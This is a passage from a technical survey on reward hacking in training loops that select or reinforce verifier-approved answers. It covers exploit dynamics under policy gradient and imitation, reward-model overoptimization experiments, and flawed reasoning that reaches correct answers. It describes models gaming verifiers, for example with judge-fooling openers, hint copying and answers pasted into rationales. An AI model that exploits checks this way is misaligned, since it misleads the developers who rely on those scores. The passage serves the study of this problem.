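In this model, policy gradient is safer than imitation when correct answers are in the majority, because it removes nearly all the exploits that imitation would preserve. On hard prompts, it removes nearly all the correct answers instead. With an even mix of easy and hard prompts, the two methods end with similar shares of exploits, 46% for imitation and 50% for policy gradient.

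The one-half threshold also depends on having a single correct answer. Suppose correct answers make up 20% of the model's outputs, split among 100 wordings at 0.2% each, while the exploit is always the same text, at 1%. The exploit is then the most likely approved answer, and its share of approved answers grows from 4.8% under the same dynamics. Real correct solutions vary in wording, and some known exploits, such as the "Thought process:" opener that fooled judging models, are always the same few tokens.

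### Exploits that work on many prompts

In a neural network, the answers to different prompts share weights, so training favours methods that work across many prompts. Suppose there are n identical copies of the three-answer prompt. Each copy has its own score for its correct answer, but one shared score controls the exploit on all of them. The shared score receives n times as many updates, so the exploit share now grows whenever it exceeds 1/(n + 1). With 100 prompts, an exploit share of 1% is enough. If instead the correct method is shared and each prompt needs its own exploit, such as a memorized list of expected outputs, the correct method has the advantage.

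Moya and colleagues give the condition for any model that follows the exact gradient, assuming a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let v_c, v_e and v_r be the gradients of the log of the total probability of correct, exploiting and rejected answers over all prompts, and let s be the exploit share. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_e}{p_c}=a(1-a)\Big[(v_e-v_c)\cdot(v_c-v_r)+s\,\lVert v_e-v_c\rVert^2\Big]$$

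and the share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct ones, and it can be negative. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because exploits contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share, so a growing share tends to reinforce itself. In the three-answer example the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2s, which gives the one-half rule.

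If an exploit is the same on every prompt, its gradients from different prompts point the same way and add up to a long v_e. When each prompt must be solved differently, the gradients of the correct answers partly cancel, leaving a short v_c. If they cancel completely, the bracket is positive for any exploit share above zero.

A growing exploit share does not always mean that the model is getting worse, because the acceptance rate rises too. Correctness falls only when

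$$a\,\frac{ds}{dt}>(1-s)\,\frac{da}{dt}$$

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulated model that starts with an acceptance rate of two thirds. When exploits made up half of the approved answers at the start, correctness fell throughout the run. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, it rose throughout. In a further test, they held the starting shares and the approved answers fixed and found that changing only the features of the rejected answers was enough to change whether correctness eventually declined.

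This also applies to selection, because its first step follows the same gradient. Fitting the kept samples fully does reduce the share of exploits, because a model with a higher share than its training samples gives those samples a lower likelihood. But this correction works only on prompts that have kept samples. On other prompts, an exploit learned elsewhere can appear for the first time, and it will pass the next round's filter.

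### A test with a two-digit verifier

Moya and colleagues also tested the theory on the language model Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gives six digits and a table that turns each digit into a two-digit code, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are correct and whose first ten contain an error, so copying the hint gets full reward. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, drawing 320 samples in all.

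Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions. A different starting mixture gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

These runs confirm the predicted direction, but under conditions that strongly favour the exploit. Exploits made up 56% of approved answers at the start of the first experiment and 61% at the start of the second, and copying the hint works on every prompt, so we can't tell whether a rare exploit would have taken over. The experiments also had no selection run for comparison. If prompts were similar in their acceptance rates and exploit shares, a perfect imitator of the approved answers would have ended at about 44% correct, far better than 2.2%.

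The same experiment tested a remedy in which audits supply the true labels of some approved answers. Moya and colleagues use these labels to estimate which change to the weights would make exploits more likely, remove the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and subtract the rest from each GRPO update. Correctness reached 97.2% when every approved answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were, which took 72 audits per run. Leaving out the removal step slowed the early rounds but eventually gave 98.4%, so the labels seem to matter much more than that step. A developer using selection could use the audits more simply, by training only on answers that an audit has confirmed, although Moya and colleagues did not try this.

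### What the verdicts can't reveal

The earlier result was that no monitor can detect exploits from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove two further limits on training without audits. No method that uses only the verifier's verdicts can be guaranteed to identify whether a particular approved answer is correct, or to make exploits rarer without also making correct answers rarer. The proof takes any assignment of "correct" and "wrong" to the approved answers under which the model produces both kinds, and swaps the two labels. The verdicts stay the same, so a training procedure that never sees the true labels runs identically in both versions. Any guess about a particular approved answer that is right in one version is therefore wrong in the other. Similarly, a correction that makes exploits rarer without making correct answers rarer in one version must make correct answers rarer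 in the other.

The argument about guessing requires only a fixed verifier and a training procedure that does not use the truth. Selection meets both conditions, so the limit applies to it unchanged. Moya and colleagues state the result about corrections in terms of continuous gradient updates, but the swap also works for a whole round of filtering and fine-tuning. Removing duplicates, preferring short answers or adding a KL penalty may help on a particular task, but none of them can be guaranteed to help.

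These worst-case results treat every labelling of the approved answers as possible, but developers usually know more. Someone who reads a program and sees a table of expected outputs knows that the program isn't a sorting algorithm, which rules out the swapped version. The theorem doesn't apply to a filter that looks for such tables, but only because the filter uses information that the original verifier lacked.

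### Graded scores and compounding caps

If the verifier ranks exploits above correct answers, further rounds are much more dangerous. One round of best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely, but the next round starts from the raised probability. If no two answers tie and the model imitates the selected answers perfectly, k rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-nᵏ.

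If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and outscores every other answer, a developer using best-of-5 can make it common within nine rounds. After eight rounds, the cap is 5⁸, or about 390,000 times the starting probability, and the model gives the exploit 32% of the time. After nine, the cap exceeds one million times the starting probability, so it no longer limits the exploit, which makes up 86% of answers. The nine rounds use only 45 samples per prompt, while a single round would need nearly two million to reach the same rate. The cap still compounds if the developer retrains from the original weights each round, as STaR does, because the samples come from the latest model.

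These percentages are averages over possible outcomes, and the exploit must appear in a sample before training can reinforce it. With 10,000 prompts, the 50,000 samples in round one have only about a 5% chance of containing it. Exploits that are already slightly more common, or that the network can reach by generalizing from milder ones, don't have this obstacle.

The effect of selection also compounds when higher-scoring answers are only more likely to be kept. When K is large, one round of the process that Ferbach and colleagues describe multiplies each answer's probability by eʳ, up to a common factor, where r is the answer's reward. If an exploit scores one point more than the correct answers, its probability relative to theirs therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 per round. They show that t rounds give the same model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/t,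 so running more rounds is equivalent to weakening the penalty, even though the procedure itself contains no penalty.

They also analyse training on a mixture of selected samples and a fixed reference dataset, which can stop the compounding. With best-of-5, the compounding stops if less than a fifth of each round's data comes from the model. If a tenth does, any exploit stays below 1.8 times its frequency in the reference data under their update rule. This limit is severe for a developer who turned to the model's own answers because good data was scarce.

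### Retraining on data from an imperfect filter

Research on model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on their own output, asks a related question: how good does a filter have to be? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer it for a two-class problem. A generator labels points and gets a fraction p of the labels wrong. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, and the developer trains a new linear classifier on what is left. With unlimited data, the classifier is perfectly accurate if

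$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and wrong on every point if p is above this threshold. The condition says that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. A verifier that keeps every correct label and a tenth of the wrong ones can thus cope with a generator that is wrong up to 91% of the time.

This optimistic result depends on the strong assumptions that the points come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions or something similar, the verifier decides on each example independently, and there is only one round. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the result treats the generator's mistakes as random noise on the labels. Random mistakes average out over unlimited data, but exploits follow a pattern that the model can learn, so they do not disappear just because they are in the minority.

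Feng and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, using verifiers that let wrong predictions through at random. Without a filter, a model trained on 10 million generated examples did worse than the generator, which had learned from 200,000 real ones. The new model did better than the generator when the verifier passed fewer than roughly 54% of the wrong predictions. In a test on news summaries, Llama-2 wrote the summaries and Llama-3 chose which ones to train on. Llama-3 was the better summarizer but chose training examples no better than random selection did, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier.

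Yi and colleagues study systematic error over many rounds in linear regression. The true relationship is y = xᵀθ* plus Gaussian noise. The verifier has its own estimate of the parameter, θ_c, and approves a data point if y is close enough to xᵀθ_c. The tolerance must be wide enough to include θ* among the possible parameters. The developer uses real data only once, to make the first estimate. In each later round, the developer generates new values of y from the current estimate, the verifier filters them, and the developer refits on the approved points alone. The analysis also assumes that the inputs lie along perpendicular directions, with the same number of approved points in each.

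One round can improve the estimate if many points are approved and the verifier's bias is small, because filtering discards values that noise in the original data had pushed far off. If the number of approved points per round keeps growing, the estimate converges to θ_c, whatever the true value is. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit. The estimate therefore converges to the true value if the verifier is unbiased, but even a slight bias may cause the error to fall at first and then rise again.

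Here too the verifier only answers yes or no, but unlike in the fixed-share result, the model keeps drifting because it imitates the approved values imperfectly. Suppose the true value is 0, but the verifier treats it as 1 and approves anything between −1 and 3. The current model produces values around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. When the estimate starts at 0, the approved values average 0.28. A perfect imitator would reproduce the truncated distribution and stay there. The regression model can only shift its whole bell curve to 0.28, which restores the tails that the filter had cut off. The next round cuts them again, removing more from the low side than from the high side, so the estimate moves to 0.47, then 0.60, and eventually to 1. Language models are far more flexible than this, but they don't reproduce a filtered distribution exactly either, and filtering whatever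 they restore can pull them further towards the verifier's errors.

Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a discriminator rated most realistic. With a discriminator trained on 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and levelled off close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker discriminators, quality levelled off earlier or declined, as the theory predicts for a biased verifier. They also ran 15 rounds with a small language model that wrote news summaries, and quality rose and then held steady. That run could not have shown whether the model was exploiting flaws in the checker, because the same word-overlap score was used to select the summaries and to measure their quality.

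## Experiments with learned reward models

Learned reward models give graded scores, so enough optimization against them should let exploits displace good answers. To test this, researchers train a small reward model, the proxy, on the verdicts of a better judge. They optimize a language model's answers against the proxy, then have the judge score the results and treat its score as the true reward. The judge is usually a much larger reward model, called the gold model, because paying people to compare thousands of answers is expensive.

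### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this design. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They used it to score pairs of answers to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as better, which produced 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10% for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO without a KL penalty.

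With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The starting model scores zero. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own constants, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve still predicted the gold scores well. The PPO curve is less reliable at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

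The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen as round numbers for illustration, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. Reaching it takes about 147 samples per question and gives a gold score of 1. The score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 samples and to 0.66 with 60,000. The whole gain would disappear at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

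PPO's decline is gentler because log d grows more slowly than d. Whatever the constants, PPO's curve returns to zero gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n. Few runs would go that far, but the difference in shape matters when comparing the methods at equal KL.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a rambling description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes. The gold model evidently makes mistakes too, since it scored this answer at 0.55, slightly above the sponge's 0.48.

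Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps scoring them higher even when the extra length makes them worse. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise were normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score would be real on average, so the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score.

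Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

### PPO and best-of-n on each basis

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n because each of its steps builds on the previous one. Without a KL penalty, its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At equal KL, PPO has therefore gained less from the proxy and also overoptimized it less. At 6 nats, best-of-n might already be past its peak while PPO is still improving, but this wouldn't show that PPO is safer, because PPO would have done less optimization.

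PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy score, but some differences remain. PPO starts with a larger gap between its proxy and gold scores, so it needs a higher proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n. It later peaks at a higher gold score than best-of-n does.

When best-of-n and PPO reach the same modest gold score, best-of-n has a smaller gap between its proxy and gold scores, so by that measure it exploits the proxy less. Only PPO reaches the highest gold scores, so the two methods can't be compared there. The experiment also doesn't allow a fair comparison at equal numbers of samples, because best-of-n draws n samples every time it answers a question, while PPO does its sampling during training.

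When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping early. This is disappointing because in theory a penalized policy gradient and selection can share the same optimum. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues also tried a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence that more capable models don't exploit a reward model more. But the researchers tested only two sizes and did not think either model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Current models are far more capable, so I wouldn't put much weight on this result.

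A developer can also collect new labels and retrain the proxy during a run. Under the PPO curve, splitting the run into k equal stages with a fresh proxy for each adds βd log k to the final gold score. This extrapolation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances sum to d. Repeated rounds of selection against one fixed verifier do not produce this gain.

### Conservative reward models

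If errors in a single proxy cause the decline, several proxies might correct for one another's errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this with both methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used open models, with 1.4 billion parameters in the policy, between 7 million and 1.3 billion in the proxies, and 7 billion in the gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the gold model's labels because real annotators often disagree.

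They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose four models give an exploit a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give an honest answer 1.5. The exploit scores higher under the mean, by 2 to 1.5. The honest answer scores higher under the other two methods, by 1.5 to 1 with the lowest score and by 1.5 to 0 with the variance penalty at λ = 0.5.

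For best-of-n, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance removed overoptimization up to 12,500 samples per prompt. Using the ensemble's mean score did not remove it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The same two rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, and its performance dropped considerably. A KL penalty was therefore useful here, unlike in the earlier experiment.

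This is some evidence that selection exploits a reward model less than PPO does, at least when the reward model is an ensemble. The five members shared their training data and pretrained weights, so they probably shared some errors. PPO can keep moving towards answers that all five overrate, whereas best-of-n can only choose from the starting model's samples. But Coste and colleagues did not match the amount of optimization, and 3,000 PPO steps may have optimized more strongly against the ensemble than selection from 12,500 samples did.

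The KL figures don't settle this. Coste and colleagues report KLs of up to 8.4 nats for best-of-n and below 150 nats for most PPO runs, but they estimated PPO's KL as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so if they applied this formula to whole answers, as written, an estimate of 150 nats means the true KL is at most about 17 nats.

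Adversarial training can also make a single reward model pessimistic, without an ensemble. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses such a model to select among 16 to 128 samples on a task based on film reviews. The selected responses beat human-written ones 37% to 39% of the time. With an ordinary proxy, the win rate was lower throughout but rose from 28% with 16 samples to 34% with 128. Since it showed no decline, 128 samples may not have been enough to overoptimize the proxy.

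### Softened selection

Another remedy leaves the reward model alone and makes the selection less greedy. Softened best-of-n draws n answers and returns answer i with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where r_i is its proxy score. When λ is zero, the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the value of λ that maximizes the true reward.

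They reused the data from the ensemble experiments, which had 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with 0% or 25% label noise, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The rise and fall in true reward was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. With a well-chosen λ, true reward reached the peak and then stayed almost level as n grew.

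Individual runs varied more than the smooth curves in the earlier work. In some, the true reward fell from the start, so any selection made the answers worse. In others, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium n, then rose late. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may appear early, while a proxy trained on less may give a misleading gain at small n. They do not explain the late recoveries.

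They also state a theorem that as n grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They claim it holds for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that is too general. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n returns a good answer 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with four, 5% with 50 and almost always with 10,000, so the true reward rises, falls and rises again. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't assume it is the only one.

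Choosing λ also requires true scores for a sample of answers. A developer with those scores could use them to choose n or to stop a PPO run at its peak.

### Results with newer models

The early experiments used models that are now very weak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n part with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score across all values of n grew with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, though log M itself did almost as well. Under either fit, the returns to more data are small. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

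Aouad and colleagues report that the same law holds for an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They tested this without training a policy, by giving each of the 8,192 answers a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The resulting distribution is the penalized optimum restricted to those answers. The agreement supports the theoretical link between selection and penalized policy gradients, but the test doesn't cover what happens when PPO finds answers that the starting model would almost never give.

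*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports PPO runs with several baseline reward models in which scores from a separate judge began to fall early while the proxy scores, from the reward model used in training, kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of short stories and trained policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step, the current policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes that story more likely relative to the other. Like policy-gradient training, this method keeps sampling from the current policy and makes rejected answers less likely.

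Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model, a judge with 32 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model. Training a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with that judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, on a scale like chess Elo ratings, and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the untrained judge was rated 542 at the same step. A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore poorly predicts how reliable it will remain when a policy is optimized against it.

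The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain. They differed in training method as well as format. The gold model was also a direct judge, so it may have shared some errors with the direct proxies. A limited check with another learned judge was inconclusive.

### Fine-tuning on the picks

Best-of-n in these experiments is a single selection step with no training, so its curves don't show the results of rejection-sampling fine-tuning or expert iteration. A model fine-tuned on the selected answers could use an exploit on new prompts, or it could fail to learn the exploit.

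*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to give the best-of-n answer on the first attempt. Apart from a small correction for repeated answers, the best-of-n distribution maximizes a KL-penalized objective with reward log F(y) and penalty strength 1/(n − 1). F(y) is again the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y. A developer can approximate this distribution by training the model to imitate the best-of-n picks or by using policy gradient on that reward. Imitation pushes the model to cover every kind of pick, while policy gradient concentrates it on the most likely ones.

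On a news-summary task with n = 8, imitation alone raised proxy scores less than policy gradient or an even mixture of the two. On a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters, a version of the mixture also achieved more proxy reward per nat than REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their reward is harder to hack because it depends only on an answer's rank. An answer with an absurdly high score would then get no more reward than any other top-scoring answer, which should help with heavy-tailed errors but not with an exploit that ranks first. They did not score the models with a better judge, so the conjecture remains untested.

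In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) also tested a fine-tuned model. They trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and used it to improve a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Their version of expert iteration was a single round of fine-tuning on best-of-n picks. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Human win rate |
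| --- | --- |
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7% |
| Starting model | 44.3% |

Each figure has a margin of about 1.7 points, so the fine-tuned model was not clearly better than the starting model. Because it improved so little, its results provide almost no evidence about whether imitation is safer at a given level of performance. PPO did best, which is consistent with its higher peak in the gold-model experiment. As the reward model's scores rose further, human win rates eventually fell, so overoptimization also occurs with human judges.

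A synthetic judge can still give misleading results. When Dubois and colleagues used a single GPT-4 prompt in place of people for both training and evaluation, overoptimization disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human ranking. Yet GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%). The results seem to have differed because GPT-4's verdicts varied much less than people's. Overoptimization returned in a simulation that used 13 different judges and reversed 25% of the training labels at random.

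The crowdworkers were also imperfect judges because they tended to prefer longer answers. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, so some of the apparent gain in quality may have come from exploiting a length bias that the reward model had learned from its human labels.

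## Experiments on right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An answer key is usually more reliable than a learned reward model, but it covers only the final answer. If a developer also wants sound reasoning, every right answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive. Researchers have known about this problem since the earliest STaR-type loops and can measure it by having people or a stronger model read the reasoning.

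### What STaR achieved

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On sums of numbers with up to five digits, the model reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to answer without showing its work. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 30 times larger.

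A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, and simple word-similarity rules reach about 30%. Some of STaR's right answers came with empty rationales, which stated that the answer must have some property and then asserted that the chosen option had it. Even so, the reasoning seems to have improved on average. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. This is modest evidence, because the crowdworkers judged how well a rationale justified its answer, and a persuasive rationale can be unsound.

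Zelikman and colleagues warned that tasks where guesses are often right, such as yes-or-no questions, produce many poor rationales, and they called filtering these out an open problem. They also tried replacing the hints that STaR gives on failed questions with sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The resulting models were consistently worse. More right answers came from wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the written work eventually became meaningless.

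### The arithmetic of lucky guesses

Suppose a model reasons soundly on a fraction s of its attempts and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, with probability g of being right. The share of approved rationales that are unsound is then

$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

| Task | Chance of a lucky guess | Unsound share if s = 30% | Unsound share if s = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two options | 50% | 53.8% | 90.5% |
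| Five options | 20% | 31.8% | 79.2% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.9% |

When s = 30%, more than half of the kept rationales are unsound on a two-option task, compared with about one in 430 on the numerical task. Sampling more answers per question raises the unsound share if the developer keeps one right answer per question, because ten guesses at a five-option question include the right option 89% of the time.

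Training on this mixture can still help. Perfect imitation leaves the share of exploits unchanged only on the questions in the training set. On new questions, some of the model's guesses are wrong, and the filter removes them. If the model reproduces the same mixture on new questions, each round multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound attempts by 1/g, where g is the chance that a guess passes the filter. On two-option questions, a model that starts at 30% sound reasoning would reach 46%, 63% and 77% over three rounds. A model that starts at 5% would reach only 17% after two rounds, and its accuracy would rise from 52.5% to 59%.

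This improvement requires fresh questions. If the developer reuses questions, as STaR does, the model may memorize the answers, and then its unsound rationales pass every time.

The task's design also affects g. A model can often eliminate an implausible option without solving the problem, which raises its chance of guessing right above one half on a two-option question. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that plausible wrong options made reinforcement learning effective even with two choices.

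Developers can also look for agreement among samples. The training recipe in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model, favours questions whose kept samples agree on the final answer, to guard against lucky guesses. Suppose a model reliably solves 30% of two-option questions and guesses independently on the others. Keeping only the questions it gets right eight times out of eight would cut the share of guesses among the kept answers from 54% to 0.9%. But a shortcut that gives the same right answer every time would still pass, and the filter would discard many of the hard questions.

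### Training on certified reasoning

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that checks the reasoning as well as the answers. They used PrOntoQA, which consists of true-or-false logic problems that take one to five steps. Many of the problems use invented concepts, such as "Every wumpus is feisty", so common sense doesn't reveal the answer.

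The LogicGuide tool connects the model to a theorem prover. The model first translates the problem's assumptions into formal statements. Whenever the model marks a step as an inference, the tool lets it write only conclusions that follow from those statements. The model then restates the step in ordinary language, so the finished rationale can serve as training data.

Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Without LogicGuide, training on every rationale that reached the right answer gave no meaningful improvement. With LogicGuide, training on every right answer raised accuracy on new problems from 72% to 80% after one round. Training only on right answers that the prover had certified raised it to as much as 86%.

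The difference between no gain and 86% overstates the effect of filtering, because LogicGuide also changed how the model wrote its solutions. The comparison between 80% and 86% is fairer, because both models used LogicGuide. The model at 80% had also trained on solutions that made a few valid inferences and then guessed. Six points is not a large gap for such experiments. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), RFT runs on hard problems varied by 4 to 8 points depending on the data and random seed.

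The prover verifies the inferences but not the translation. In 1.6% of guided solutions, the model validly derived a wrong answer, usually because it had dropped a "not" when translating. The answer key would reject these solutions, so each check catches some errors that the other misses.

Fine-tuning on unchecked rationales did help a stronger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned it on 120 of its own correct solutions to synthetic logic problems, then tested it on ReClor, a set of questions from exams such as the LSAT. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% when the model had written the solutions alone, and to 65% when it had written them with LogicGuide.

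### Wrong reasons that did not block improvement

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) also found in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that a model could improve without any check on its reasoning. Their method, TRICE, stores one rationale for each question. At every step, it samples a new rationale for each question in a small batch, replaces the old one if the new one reaches the right answer, and then trains on the stored rationales. One version also subtracts a term based on the new samples, which reduces noise and makes failed rationales less likely.

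They used PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, and trained only a short block of numbers placed before the prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K and on 27 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard was as follows:

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STaR | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Rejection sampling | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| TRICE with the noise-reducing term | 74.7% | 72.8% |
| Training to answer without reasoning | 19.4% | 70.4% |

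Phan and colleagues report that TRICE sometimes reached right answers for wrong reasons, but that this did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that their base models were more likely to produce good rationales from the start because they were stronger than GPT-J. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If a model guesses at random on a five-option task whenever its reasoning is unsound, raising the rate of sound reasoning from 5% to 30% cuts the share of kept answers with unsound reasoning from 79% to 32%.

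They measured accuracy but did not formally evaluate the quality of the reasoning, and they call a rationale valid if it reaches the right answer. The model could have become more accurate while still reasoning unsoundly on many questions.

Researchers who tested STaR on 27 tasks attribute its weak results to memorization. By the end of training, STaR could reproduce its training rationales almost perfectly on 19 of the tasks, so any faulty rationales would probably pass the checker again in the next round.

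Showing the model the answer also produces unsound rationales. Phan and colleagues trained a separate model to write rationales with the answer in view, a method they rejected. The model learned to reason almost exactly as it would have without the answer, then paste the answer in at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between reasoning with and without the answer was 0.61 nats up to the final-answer section and 42.5 nats within it. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with STaR's hints, where the model often wrote rationales like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious". The developers rewrote the prompt and had a judging model keep only rationales that read like independent analysis. Because this filter judges how a rationale reads, a model could learn to pass it by imitating independent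 analysis.

### Trace error under expert iteration

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used a base model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K. For each of ten systems, human annotators checked the reasoning step by step on 200 problems with right final answers. Final-answer error is the share of problems a method gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

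The paper calls its training reinforcement learning, but every run is expert iteration. The runs began either from the base model with five worked examples in its prompt or from a copy fine-tuned on GSM8K's human-written solutions. Uesato and colleagues tried three ways of selecting from 96 samples:

- They kept solutions with the right final answer, as STaR does.
- They kept the solution that scored highest under an outcome reward model, which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right.
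- They built a solution one step at a time, choosing each step with a process reward model trained on human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct.

At test time, each system also drew 96 solutions and chose among them, by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Start | Expert iteration selects by | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
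| Prompted | Final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answer | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
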